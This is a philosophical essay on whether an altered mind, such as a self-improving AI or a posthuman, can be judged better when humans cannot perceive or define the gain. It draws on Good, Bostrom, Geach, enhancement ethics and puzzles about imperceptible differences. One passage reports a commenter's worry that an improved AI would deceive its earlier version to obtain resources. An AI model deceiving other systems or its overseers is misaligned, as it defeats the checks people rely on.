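# Judging Improvement Beyond Human Understanding

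## The objection and what it assumes

Judging improvement beyond human understanding is a problem in the philosophy of human enhancement and of artificial intelligence. It arises when someone alters a mind, and its makers or the mind itself report that it is now better, but no human can see or state how. The mind might be a machine that has rewritten its own program, or a person becoming a posthuman, a being with at least one capacity far beyond what any present human can attain. The evaluator is whoever judges the report, and may be a person, a group, a machine or the changed mind itself. An evaluator needs a standard, a criterion by which one state counts as better than another. Critics object that in such a case there is no standard available, or none except present human thinking applied to itself, so talk of improvement is empty.

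In a simple version of the case, a laboratory lets a system revise itself overnight. The next morning it does exactly as well on the old tests as before, but its output includes a claim that it now understands its work in a way the staff have no concepts for. The critics think the staff should neither believe nor disbelieve this claim, because "better" has no meaning here.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, gave the classic statement of the machine version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The meaning of "better"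 is fairly clear at the start of this argument, because Good's definition measures machines against human performance. Several generations later, both of the machines being compared would surpass every human, and it is unclear who could judge which is better.

The problem also stems from a comparison with chimpanzees that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in *Transhumanist Values* (2003). Chimpanzees lack the cognitive means to understand human ambitions, philosophies and societies, and humans may be similarly unable to understand those of posthumans. Bostrom attributed this limit to a lack of brainpower, not to posthuman concepts being inexpressible in any finite sentence of human language. A similar lack stops anyone from visualising a 200-dimensional hypersphere or reading the whole Library of Congress with perfect recall. Yet a student can calculate the hypersphere's volume (π^100 divided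 by 100! for a radius of 1), so people can know a good deal about something they cannot picture.

The chimpanzee comparison also has a weakness. Humans make it as the more capable species, and they already assume that human philosophy is worth having. A human evaluating a posthuman is in the chimpanzee's position. So the comparison makes it plausible that some concerns are beyond human reach, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular strange mind has such concerns, or whether they are good ones.

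### Three forms of the objection

People who raise the objection tend to run together three claims that need different answers:

- Perception: no evaluator perceives any difference between the mind before the change and the mind after it.
- Definition: no evaluator can define the standard by which the later state would be better.
- Circularity: any standard an evaluator does use is present human cognition measuring itself.

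The perception form appears whenever a new AI model disappoints its users. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the programmer Sean Goedecke uses chess to explain the disappointment. He plays badly enough that engines from the early 1980s would beat him. Without an objective measure of chess strength, he would have seen engines go from laughable to unbeatable and then seem to stop improving once they passed him, although modern engines have double the ratings of those early ones.

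A small public test from 2025 partly fits the pattern. OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 with about ten times the computation of GPT-4. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, found everything a little better, but not in ways that were "trivial to point to". Karpathy then showed the public unlabelled answers from an older model and the new one to five prompts. *On GPT-4.5* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reports that voters preferred the older model's answer in four of the five. Mowshowitz preferred it in three, and one of his readers said the most obvious thing about the pairs was how similar they were. Five prompts are too few to show whether voters missed an improvement or there was little improvement in jokes and verse to notice. A count of correct answers can still show a difference that people don't notice in conversation. On SimpleQA,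 a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% correctly, against 38.2% for the earlier GPT-4o.

In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) gives a more ordinary reason why people miss improvements. In June 2023 the best model scored barely above chance on a set of very hard science questions, and by September 2024 a model had outscored human experts. Most people never do graduate-level science, so they had no occasion to see the change. Still, a person or a test detected it, as with the chess engines. These cases show that a particular evaluator may miss a gain. The perception form needs the much stronger premise that nobody notices anything, and it also assumes that an unnoticed difference cannot make a mind better.

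*The problem I have with the singularity*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, contains a clear example of the definition form ("singularity" is a later name for the runaway process Good described). One participant protested that nobody can simply invoke "adaptive self-improvement", because improvement requires a way to sort "better" from "not-better". If something in a simulation adapted and gained the ability to add two numbers, the participant asked, how would anyone identify that this had happened, how would the system determine that it should keep the ability, and what would prevent later changes from overwriting it? Another participant answered that machine learning engineers routinely deal with this by setting clear objectives and measuring performance statistically until the system reaches the required level, but conceded that steering the long-term evolution of a self-aware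 machine is a different matter, with no easy answers.

That reply works where people can write down the objective beforehand, but the critic denies that they can do so for a mind beyond us. The critic's questions about addition, however, are of two kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on progress distinguishes the question of whether a theory defines human well-being from the question of what causes long-term improvement. By that division, identifying a new ability as good depends on the standard, while keeping and protecting it depend on the mechanism. An ability may therefore have been a gain even if the system later loses it.

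*Levels of AI self-improvement* states a stricter version, that nobody can quantify improvement without a measure of intelligence. This is true but weaker than the objection, since an evaluator can often rank two states without putting a number on either. Goedecke declines to define "smart" but still insists that GPT-4 is smarter than GPT-3.5. He thinks people know the difference is real even if they cannot say exactly what it is. So the definition form assumes that an evaluator must put a standard into words before applying it.

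The circularity form of the objection appeared in 2011 in a comment on a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, who had likened a general theory of intelligence to a general theory of "betterness". The commenter argued that a self-improving AI has no pattern of a more intelligent AI to compare itself with, so it can evaluate only an intelligence equivalent to its own. It cannot tell whether a more intelligent mind is sane or insane. According to the commenter, people have the same trouble and choose their advisers by whether the advice is welcome. The commenter also raised a practical worry that the improved version would have a strong incentive to deceive the unimproved one to get its resources.

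In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) likewise lists testing intelligence above a system's own level as an unsolved problem. He also reports Hugo de Garis's point that the changes a self-improving system makes to its top-level structures are hard to assess, because no higher module judges those structures.

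In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, made a related claim about the standard rather than the judge. He said in a webcast, covered in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (Sullivan, 2025), that humans think of themselves as general only because they cannot think of the problems they are unable to apprehend. On this view "general intelligence" is a name for human-level intelligence, and a test of it would measure how closely something resembles us. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called LeCun "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Sullivan also summarises other critics, who reply that humans can be generalists even if they do some tasks badly and cannot imagine others. The dispute over the word hardly matters here. If LeCun is right, human standards are partial because they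 leave out problems that nobody has thought of, but that would not show that they give wrong answers about the problems they cover.

The 2011 comment is too strong as it stands. A participant in *The problem I have with the singularity* pointed out that the builders of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the grandmaster Garry Kasparov, were not chess champions themselves. They could still tell that their machine had won, because the rules of chess settle who wins. The example doesn't resolve the worry about sanity, since winning a game is no evidence that a mind's judgement is sound in anything else. The circularity form of the objection assumes that an evaluator who applies a standard with human faculties measures only human faculties. There may be an argument for this in the case of some standards, but it doesn't follow merely from the fact that humans are doing the measuring.

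Critics often combine the objections about definition and circularity into a dilemma in which either there is no standard, or there is one and it is merely ours. This is fair enough, as long as nobody treats an answer to one objection as an answer to the other. A precise test for the laboratory's system would answer the complaint that no standard exists, but not the complaint that the staff wrote it.

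### Perceiving, defining and checking

A beginner watching two chess masters can define a standard and check a result without perceiving the difference in the players' strength. A difference is perceptible if the evaluator can notice it when comparing the two states directly. Both masters' moves look equally mysterious to the beginner, so the difference in strength is not perceptible. A standard is definable if the evaluator can state it before the change takes place. The beginner can easily state that the stronger player is the one who wins more games over a long match. A result is checkable if the evaluator can test whether it is correct without understanding how anyone reached it. A beginner who knows the rules can confirm that a final position is checkmate by trying every legal reply.

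Small changes to the example produce the other combinations. After watching for an afternoon, the beginner may notice that one master's play has an ease or boldness that the other's lacks, but be unable to define a standard that captures the difference. Or the beginner may define the best move as the one that secures the best result against perfect opposition. This standard is exact, but in most middlegame positions nobody can check a move against it because there are far too many possible continuations. People can also check a claim without defining the larger concept involved. Someone who has never considered what makes a strong player can still play out the moves on the board to confirm a master's remark that a certain capture loses the queen.

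The laboratory's staff see no difference in their system and cannot define a standard for the understanding it claims. This does not settle whether they could check something it produces with that understanding, which they have not yet tried to do.

### Being, calling and believing

We can ask three questions about the change: whether it is an improvement, whether we may call it one, and whether we have reason to believe it is one. Much of the objection's force comes from confusing these questions. A critic starts with a point about belief, that nobody can tell whether the mind is better, and infers that nobody is entitled to call the change an improvement, and then that no improvement has taken place.

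Neither inference is safe. Someone who has a winning lottery ticket but hasn't checked the numbers is better off by a standard she already holds, without knowing it. Goedecke's chess engines would have kept improving even if he had had no ratings and no reason to think they were improving. Willison (2026) describes the coding models of November 2025 as getting incrementally better until they crossed an "invisible capability line", after which they could solve a whole group of harder problems. If he is right, the small steps before the line were already gains, even though nobody could yet see their value.

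In every one of these examples, someone eventually detected the improvement, and nobody can give an example of an improvement that no one ever detects. The examples therefore count only against a critic who demands that we recognise an improvement now. A critic can still hold that being better just consists in being recognisable as better by some evaluator at some time.

People can properly use the word "improvement" in questions and guesses before they have any evidence of it. The laboratory's staff understand what they are asking when they ask whether the system has become better at finding errors in proofs. The critics do have a case when the staff ask only whether the system has become better and cannot say at what or for whom, because it is then much less clear that they have asked anything.

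The objectors' case is strongest on the question of what to believe, where enthusiasts for enhancement tend to infer too much as well. Bostrom suggests it is not farfetched to suppose that extremely valuable ways of living lie outside the human range, but this doesn't show that any particular altered mind has found one. A deranged mind would be incomprehensible too, and Goedecke notes that a person who confuses you may be smarter than you or may be talking nonsense. The philosopher Andrés Vaccari goes further, arguing that unknown goods cannot serve as reasons at all. Still, an evaluator who finds no reason to believe the system's announcement has established only that the improvement is unproven, and the change may still be an improvement.

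To judge such a claim, an evaluator must therefore first find out which kind of improvement the claimant means. The evaluator must then settle whether anyone has to perceive the gain, and whether anyone has to be able to define the standard, or even conceive of it, beforehand. If the change brings a new standard with it, the evaluator must also decide how far the present standard may judge the new one. The next step is to consider the evidence: measurements on a scale that does not stop at human performance, results that someone can check without understanding them, and the testimony of those who have already changed. If the system has judged its own changes, the evaluator also needs a reason to trust that judgement. Only then can the evaluator decide what to call the change, since that decision depends on all the others.

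## Say which kind of improvement is claimed

A report that a mind has improved is incomplete if it leaves out what the mind is better at, for whom it is better, and by which standard. The laboratory's system claimed to have gained a new understanding of its work. This could mean that it now finds more errors in proofs, that its existence is now more worth having, that its users will benefit, or that it is a better system all things considered. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and some could be true while others are false.

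The philosopher Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), gave a logical reason for insisting on the missing words. If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. But nobody can find out that something is a good car by learning separately that it is good and that it is a car. Geach therefore classed "good" with adjectives like "big", whose meaning depends on the noun. A big flea, for example, is not a big animal. In his view, a thing can be good or bad only as a particular kind of thing, and what counts as good varies with the kind. Calling someone a good burglar means that he is good at burglary, and the speaker need not approve of him.

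Some nouns are too empty to supply a standard. Geach thought it senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event. It was a bad thing to happen to a living organism, but a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god. "Mind" is less empty than "event", but it covers squirrels, chess players and posthumans, and it is far from obvious what a mind as such is for. Geach also said that someone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't really know what "good hygrometer" means, but does know how to find out. An evaluator who meets a strange mind is often in the same position, and has to learn what the mind does before asking whether it does it well.

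Other philosophers have objected that "good" and "bad" sometimes stand alone. A person can think a nuclear missile bad while granting that it is an excellent missile, so "bad" here cannot mean "bad as a missile". This may well refute Geach's claim that a noun is always implied, but the judgement still needs explaining. The person who calls the missile bad can say whom it would kill and why that matters, and we can ask for a similar explanation from someone who calls an altered mind better.

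### Four senses of "better"

Most claims about a changed mind fit one of four descriptions:

- Better at a task: the mind does some stated thing more accurately, quickly or reliably.
- Better for the changed being: its own life goes better. Philosophers call this prudential value.
- Better for others: the people or other beings it affects are better off.
- Better overall: the change is for the best once someone has weighed all the gains and losses.

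An improvement in one sense isn't necessarily an improvement in another. Geach's example is that a tennis stroke is a human act, but a good tennis stroke need not be a good human act. Similarly, a chess engine with a higher rating plays better but is presumably no better off, because it has no life that could go well or badly.

Writers on human enhancement disagree about whether "enhancement" should mean strengthening a capacity or improving a life. On the first view, an intervention is an enhancement if it strengthens a capacity, such as vision or alertness, so that it does more of what it normally does. Earp, Sandberg and colleagues (2014) call this the functional-augmentative approach in *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?* Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane proposed a rival, welfarist definition in 2011. Hirsch (2025) explains in *Well-being and enhancement* that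 they distinguished enhancing a capacity from enhancing a human life. They defined the second as any state of a person's biology or psychology that raises the chance of a good life in that person's circumstances.

The two definitions often conflict. Sharper hearing is a functional enhancement, but someone who lives with constant noise may be better off hearing less. Earp and colleagues discuss giving soldiers propranolol, a drug that might reduce the emotional force of their wartime memories. This would weaken a capacity but could still be an enhancement in the welfarist sense. Conversely, some people remember their own past in such detail that it interferes with daily life.

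The functional definition suits an evaluator who doesn't know what a good life would be for the changed mind, because the evaluator only has to check whether a capacity has grown. But it is less neutral than it looks. In *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher considers a definition on which technology enhances people whenever it moves their capacities beyond the normal human range. Under that definition, a drug that let people gain enormous amounts of weight would count as an enhancement. To exclude it, someone has to decide which capacities are worth enhancing, which is a value judgment.

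Hirsch objects that supporters of the welfarist definition never say what well-being is. It might be pleasure, getting what one wants, or having certain goods such as friendship and knowledge, and different interventions count as enhancements under each theory. If well-being depends even partly on a person's own attitudes, nobody can classify an intervention without consulting that person. This is already awkward with human patients, and it is harder with a posthuman because the evaluator may not know what it enjoys or wants, or which goods are open to it. "Better for the changed being" is therefore usually much harder to assess from outside than "better at a task".

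A change can be an improvement in one sense and a harm in another. Suppose a con artist, Cynthia, takes a drug that makes her much better at sensing what other people feel. She now notices when a victim is lonely or is beginning to doubt her, and she adjusts her story in time. Her capacity has improved on any functional test, but her victims lose more money. It is unclear whether Cynthia herself benefits, since she earns more but may end up in prison or never have an honest friendship. Calling the capacity "empathy" would also be ambiguous, because the word can mean either detecting other people's feelings or sharing them. If the drug had also made her share her victims' distress, she might have given up fraud.

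Earp, Thomas Douglas and Savulescu discuss more ordinary cases in *Moral Neuroenhancement* (2017). Grief counsellors who cannot distance themselves from their clients' suffering may become too exhausted to do their job well. The three philosophers conclude that a morally better person needs a higher-order ability to recognise when empathy is morally desirable and to feel or suppress it accordingly. Their proposal is plausible, but its moral standard is essential, because Cynthia may already control her empathy with great skill, and she uses that control to cheat people.

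### Whether there is anything general to improve

Claims about self-improving machines usually name intelligence as the thing that grows. In his 2011 blog post "The Betterness Explosion", Robin Hanson questioned whether this is a useful description. He imagined a genius who discovers a grand theory of betterness and uses it to make almost everything much better. He thought this sounded silly because "betterness" mostly reflects what people want, and there is little reason to expect powerful discoveries about it. Hanson thought that people who expect an intelligence explosion make a similar mistake. Calling a mind intelligent largely means that it has many good mental features, and a single theory may do little to improve them all. In the discussion below the post, he allowed that theories of betterness can exist but doubted that they would add much power, so his argument doesn't require "better"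 or "intelligent" to be meaningless.

One commenter replied that the comparison fails because no single mechanism could be adjusted to improve a cup of tea, a car and a planet. But many kinds of intelligent behaviour may depend on shared mechanisms, and improving those would improve performance in general. Another commenter thought that self-improvement could begin without any theory. Someone who had the pattern of a brain in a computer could add a batch of neurons and see whether it ran mazes better.

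The first reply seems right about the difference between the two words. As Geach held, what makes something better changes with the noun, so it would be surprising if all good things had a common mechanism. Mental abilities, however, could have common mechanisms, depending on how minds work. A larger working memory, for example, might help with arithmetic, chess and following a long argument. But the reply shows only that general improvement is possible, not that a given machine has achieved it. The proposal about mazes is more modest still, since it tests the new neurons on only one task. An evaluator would have to try other tasks to learn whether anything general had changed.

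In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly went further than Hanson and argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has no single dimension. Biologists know of many differences in how animals think, but they have no measurement that ranks a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but its other abilities are weaker than ours. Kelly thought that machine minds would likewise differ from human minds in many ways and that none of them would simply rank above us.

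Suppose a mind scores 6 out of 10 at mathematics and 6 at reading people's moods, and after a revision it scores 9 and 4. If the two abilities count equally, its total rises from 12 to 13. If reading moods counts three times as much as mathematics, its total falls from 24 to 21. We can't work out from the scores which weighting to use, so Kelly is right that there may be no answer to whether the revised mind is smarter. But if it had scored 9 and 6, it would come out ahead on every weighting that gives mathematics any weight. So even without a single dimension of intelligence, we can still rank some pairs of minds.

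Kelly would answer that such clean gains don't happen, because nobody can optimise every dimension at once. That is a reasonable rule when memory and computing time are fixed, but a designer who adds more of both may be able to improve one ability without changing the rest. Human enhancement offers less room for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), biomedical enhancements involve trade-offs because they aim at particular capacities and traits, not at whole persons. If a longer life comes with prolonged frailty, we may doubt whether the person has gained overall, even though the life is clearly longer. Trade-offs can therefore prevent us from judging whether there is an overall improvement, even when we can clearly judge each task.

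Unlike Kelly, the philosopher David Thorstad grants the idea of general intelligence for the sake of argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). But he requires anyone who predicts runaway growth to say what quantity will grow. His example is the number of transistors in the best circuits, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad asks anyone who believes this to explain in what sense of "intelligence" it is true, and why intelligence in that sense would bring a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields in which the computing power used grew exponentially while performance on the usual measures grew only linearly.

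Thorstad finds a switch of this sort, from design ability to intelligence, in an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers defended the thesis that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that relatively small differences in design capacity, such as the difference between Alan Turing and an average human, lead to large differences in what people design. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent systems.

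Good's argument for an intelligence explosion can avoid this switch if we restate it in terms of one task. Suppose each machine is better than its maker at designing machines that are themselves good at designing machines. Then the series can continue, at least for a while, whether or not general intelligence exists. But we could infer only that the last machine is extraordinarily good at designing machines that design machines. We would need separate evidence to claim that it is also better at medicine or has sounder judgement about what to build.

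### Value that keeps rising and value that peaks

Even when a named capacity has certainly grown, whoever has it may not be better off. The philosopher Nicholas Agar examines this in *Truly Human Enhancement*, where he contrasts two ideals that Danaher sets out in detail. Both ideals describe how prudential value, meaning the benefit to the person enhanced, changes as the objective degree of enhancement increases, for example in extra years of life or extra points on an intelligence test.

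On the objective ideal, increasing a capacity further never makes a person worse off, though the gains may shrink. The first 400 extra years of life might add more value than the next 400. Agar attributes this view to the transhumanists Ray Kurzweil and Max More. On the anthropocentric ideal, value can rise to a peak and then fall as the capacity grows. An extra 100 IQ points might be good for someone, but an extra 500 might leave that person worse off than a smaller increase would have. Agar doesn't think every capacity has such a peak, and he wants people to judge each case separately.

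Agar expects a peak because of a distinction he takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre between external and internal goods. A successful chess player may win prize money, which is an external good produced by playing. The player also enjoys planning a strategy and thinking through an endgame, which are goods internal to the game. Greater capacity might bring ever more external goods while destroying the activities that contain the internal ones. Agar insists that the two ideals are different ways of measuring value and that neither is simply wrong. This makes sense if only external goods count under the objective ideal and both kinds count under the anthropocentric one, because the same person could then be better off by the first measure and worse off by the second.

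Agar supports the idea of a peak with veridical engagement, which Danaher explains in *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014). We veridically engage with an activity or state when we can more or less accurately imagine ourselves doing it or being in it. Haile Gebrselassie ran the 2008 Berlin marathon in 2 hours, 3 minutes and 59 seconds, and people who run far more slowly could relate to the achievement. Agar contrasts this with runners whose blood contains respirocytes, hypothetical microscopic robots that would carry enough oxygen for a person to sprint for 15 minutes or more. An ordinary marathon would no longer challenge these runners, and they might need one of 262 miles. Agar thinks this race would interest us less.

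Agar's chess example is stronger. A modest player can read Kasparov's notes on a game and follow some of his thinking, and Kasparov was once a beginner too. Nobody can think like Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second. Agar infers that superhuman activities have no intrinsic value for us as we are now. He allows that people who became superhuman might find their new capacities thrilling and come to appreciate new goods, much as adults appreciate things that children don't.

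Danaher suspects that Agar has explained a quirk of human psychology, namely which feats excite us, without showing what we ought to value. He also finds the superhuman marathon easy enough to imagine, because he can imagine sprinting and running for a long time and sees no great difficulty in combining them. A much longer life may likewise be more of what we already have. Danaher agrees with Agar about computer chess, but he thinks that enhancements we cannot imagine may be rarer than Agar supposes. He also sees no reason why a supporter of the objective ideal must ignore internal goods, and suggests that those goods may also increase with the capacity.

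I think the first doubt is most damaging if Agar's claim is about the changed being. Most people cannot imagine what it is like to do advanced mathematics, but that is no evidence that mathematicians get nothing out of it. Agar has a better case if his claim is about someone deciding whether to change. That person has only their present interests to go on, and may have little reason to give up goods they enjoy for goods they cannot imagine. An answer to "for whom" therefore needs to specify both the person and the time, before or after the change. The two answers may differ most when the change is transformative, which in *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job* (2017) means that it significantly alters the value people place on their experiences or achievements.

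### A worked example

Zohny (2018), in *Moral enhancement and the good life*, describes a single change that is an improvement in some senses and a loss in another. A woman called Beneficent takes an imaginary drug, Altruix, to become a morally better person. She becomes kinder and more generous, which benefits the people around her. She benefits too, because she has more love in her life and feels that she is doing something meaningful.

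She keeps taking the drug. Over the following months she gives away more and more of her time and income, sells most of her furniture, loses touch with her friends and family, and donates a kidney to a stranger. She is exhausted and in pain, and she cries herself to sleep at the thought of other people's suffering. Her donations continue to improve lives around the world.

| Sense of "better" | At first | Months later |
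|---|---|---|
| At a task: helping others | Yes | Yes, and more so |
| For Beneficent | Yes | No, she is much worse off |
| For others | Yes | Yes for those she helps, but perhaps not for her friends and family |
| Overall | Yes | Depends on how much her loss counts against other people's gains |

An evaluator who wrote only "improved" would at first have been right in every row. Months later, that word would leave out the fact that matters most to anyone considering the drug. Zohny argues that we should therefore describe Altruix first of all as disabling, since it ends up ruining its users' lives. That is good advice for a doctor or a prospective user. A stranger who needs a kidney might reasonably describe the drug differently, and both descriptions can be accurate because the people giving them are answering different questions.

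More observation of Beneficent and the people she affects would settle the question in every row except perhaps the last. Two evaluators could agree about her misery and about every life she has improved, and still disagree about whether the change was for the best, because one of them thinks nobody should have to suffer that much to help others. They would be disagreeing about the standard. The laboratory staff haven't yet reached that kind of disagreement. Their system hasn't named a task or a beneficiary, so it makes sense to ask it for one.

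## Whether a gain must be perceptible to anyone

Suppose the staff ask the laboratory's system to name a task it has improved at, and it says it has become better at finding errors in proofs. They compare some of its old and new comments on proofs and still see no difference. The system may have improved anyway, because people often miss small differences, and several changes too small to notice can add up to an obvious one. Someone who accepts the perception form of the objection would nevertheless end the inquiry here, because on that view a gain that nobody perceives is not a gain.

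### Just noticeable differences

People notice an increase in weight, brightness or sweetness only if it is large enough. A just noticeable difference is the smallest increase that someone notices with a chosen probability. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* gives this definition along with Weber's law (1834), which suggests that the just noticeable difference is proportional to the starting level. If someone can just tell 102 grams from 100, they would need about 204 grams to notice a difference from 200.

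Theories of preference generally assumed that indifference is transitive, meaning that anyone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption. His counterexample, which Suzuki (2010) repeats in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, uses 401 cups of coffee. The first cup contains one cube of sugar and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. Someone who prefers one cube to five will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but not between the first and the last.

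Luce called this kind of ranking a semiorder. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, for any semiorder on a finite set, one can assign numbers to the items so that one item ranks above another exactly when its number is higher by more than a fixed threshold.

Suppose an evaluator notices only gaps of 3 units or more, and three successive versions of a mind have abilities of 0, 2 and 4 units. The evaluator sees no difference between the first and second versions, or between the second and third, but notices that the third is better than the first. From these comparisons, the evaluator can infer the two smaller gains without knowing the numbers. The third version must be better than the second, because only the third is noticeably better than the first. The second must be better than the first, because the third is noticeably better than the first but not noticeably better than the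 second.

### The argument from unnoticed steps

A more general argument doesn't assume a fixed threshold. Suppose an evaluator notices no difference between the first and middle versions, or between the middle and last, but does notice a difference between the first and last, and that difference is a gain. If neither step was a gain, the middle version is no better than the first, and the last is no better than the middle. It seems to follow that the last is no better than the first, which contradicts the assumption that the overall difference is a gain. So at least one step was a gain that the evaluator didn't notice. The same reasoning works for a thousand steps.

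The conclusion still allows some steps to be losses. If the ability goes from 0 to 2 to 1 to 3 to 4, the evaluator notices only an overall gain, but the second step was a loss. The whole gain may also come from a single step. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) describes a village that lives by fishing in a small lake. The stock recovers from extra fishing up to a point, and then taking one more fish makes it collapse. Similarly, a mind may gain nothing from several new parts until the last one allows them all to work together.

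The argument also assumes that a series contains no overall gain if none of its steps is a gain. This can fail when a mind has several abilities and nobody has said how to weigh them. Suppose a mind's scores for mathematics and for reading people's moods go from 6 and 6 to 8 and 5, then to 7 and 7, and finally to 9 and 6. Every step raises one score and lowers the other, so none is a clear gain. Yet the final mind is 3 points better at mathematics and no worse at reading moods. Once someone fixes the weights, at least one step must count as a gain, but which one may depend on the weights. A long chain of steps may also change the evaluator's values, so that the evaluator no longer judges both ends by the same standard.

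A critic who thinks that to be better is just to be recognisable as better can accept most of this. The evaluator recognised the steps from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4 by comparing both versions in each step with a third. The critic only has to stop demanding that someone notice each gain by comparing the two versions directly.

### The self-torturer and the harmless torturers

Philosophers have mostly discussed unnoticed steps in connection with pain. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes an imaginary person who wears a medical device that passes an electric current through the body. The settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the wearer cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings. Each week the wearer may turn the dial up by one setting in return for $10,000, but may never turn it down. Every turn seems worth taking, since it brings money and no additional pain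 that the wearer can feel. After 1,000 turns the wearer has $10 million but is in agony, and would much rather have stopped after ten turns with $100,000.

Derek Parfit had raised a similar problem about harming other people. In Kagan's version of his case, a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. The victim feels nothing when all the switches are off and is in tremendous pain when all are on, but cannot tell 777 switches from 778. Each torturer can therefore claim to have made no difference. Parfit replied that an imperceptible effect can still be real and matter morally. He thought the same about benefits, such as when a charitable act helps many people by a tiny amount each.

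Evaluators of minds can make the self-torturer's mistake. If they accept every revision that looks no worse than the one before, they may end up with a system obviously worse than the original. They can guard against this by keeping the original and comparing every later version with it.

### Whether a step that nobody feels can make pain worse

Three claims about the torture machine are each plausible, but they cannot all be true:

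- The victim is worse off with all the switches on than with none.
- No single switch makes the victim worse off.
- If no single switch makes the victim worse off, then all the switches together don't either.

Nobody disputes the first claim. Parfit rejects the second because he thinks a switch can make pain worse by an amount the victim doesn't notice. Many people find this hard to believe, because a pain may be only as bad as it feels. Kagan shares that doubt. He accepts that a switch changes the current, and perhaps how fast the victim's neurons fire, but he thinks neither change matters unless the victim feels a difference.

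Kagan gives up the second claim for a different reason. He thinks some of the switches make a difference the victim feels. If we ask the victim "Are you in pain?" with no switches on, the answer is no. If every state felt the same as the one before, the answer would still be no with all thousand on. It plainly isn't, so the answer must change somewhere. Kagan expects a slight change rather than a sudden one from no pain to pain. The victim might begin to hesitate, or report mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10.

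In *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, Spiekermann (2014) keeps the second claim and rejects the third. He denies that "experienced as equally harmful" is transitive, just as Luce denied that indifference is. On this view, each state can be no worse than the one before, even though the last is far worse than the first. Spiekermann thinks Kagan has replaced the victim's feelings with the victim's reports. At some step, the victim might say that it feels just like the last one but really is painful now. Quinn also rejects the transitivity of preferences, and concludes that the standard theory of rational choice needs revising.

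Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, reply to Quinn and apply their answer to the moral cases as well. They reject the second claim by appealing to repeated trials, in which we can test each setting many times and average the wearer's reports of pain. If the average is 0 out of 10 at the lowest setting and 10 at the highest, the thousand changes between neighbouring settings must add up to 10, so at least one must be a rise of 0.01 or more. A rise of 0.01 is far too small to show up in one comparison, but the two settings still differ in how they tend to feel.

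Spiekermann's complaint about reports applies here too, but I think it is a weaker objection here. If a higher setting makes the wearer more likely to report pain, and such reports are any guide to feelings, then it makes the wearer more likely to feel pain. That is a reason not to turn up the dial, even if the wearer can't feel a difference between neighbouring settings in a direct comparison. Shrader-Frechette (1987) likewise criticised Parfit's treatment of allegedly imperceptible harms and recommended assessing them as risks.

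In *Against the no-difference argument*, Elga (2023) gives a reply that relies on neither reports nor the transitivity of "exactly as bad as". He imagines a lottery over all the settings of such a machine, but a coin and three settings are enough to show how the argument works. One ticket gives the lowest setting on heads and the middle setting on tails. Another gives the middle setting on heads and the highest on tails. If neither step up makes anyone worse off, the second ticket leaves its holder no worse off than the first, however the coin lands. But both tickets give a 50% chance of the middle setting, and the remaining 50% is a chance of no pain with the first ticket and of agony with the second. The second ticket is obviously worse, so it seems that at least one of the steps must make someone worse off.

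Someone can avoid Elga's conclusion by denying that it is permissible to choose an option that leaves a person no worse off in any outcome. This denial is hard to accept in the case of pain. It may be more reasonable when the outcomes are hard to compare, as with the mind whose scores for mathematics and reading moods went up and down.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, treats Quinn's puzzle as a version of the paradox of the heap. At some point another turn of the dial is no longer worth $10,000, but it is indeterminate or unknowable which turn that is. In his precise model, each payment is worth 5 units and the total pain is about 1.333 raised to the power of the setting. The turn to setting 10 adds about 4.4 units of pain and the turn to setting 11 adds about 5.9, so the wearer should stop at 10. Real pains have no such exact values,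 but that doesn't make every turn worth taking.

This dispute matters much less when someone claims that a mind has become better at a task. Spiekermann himself gives the example of cutting butter into halves that feel equally heavy. A precise enough scale would show that one is heavier, and it would be silly to insist that they weigh the same because they feel the same. Likewise, the number of errors a mind finds in proofs doesn't depend on how its work looks to anyone. The objection remains as strong against claims that the changed mind is better off because its experiences are more pleasant.

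### Finding a difference by repeated trials

A fixed threshold of 3 units is a simplification. Horan points out in *Threshold Luce Rules* that Luce's 1956 model doesn't specify how people choose between options they cannot tell apart. They may choose at random, or they may pick the better one slightly more often without knowing why. A blind test, in which participants aren't told which option is which, can distinguish between these possibilities.

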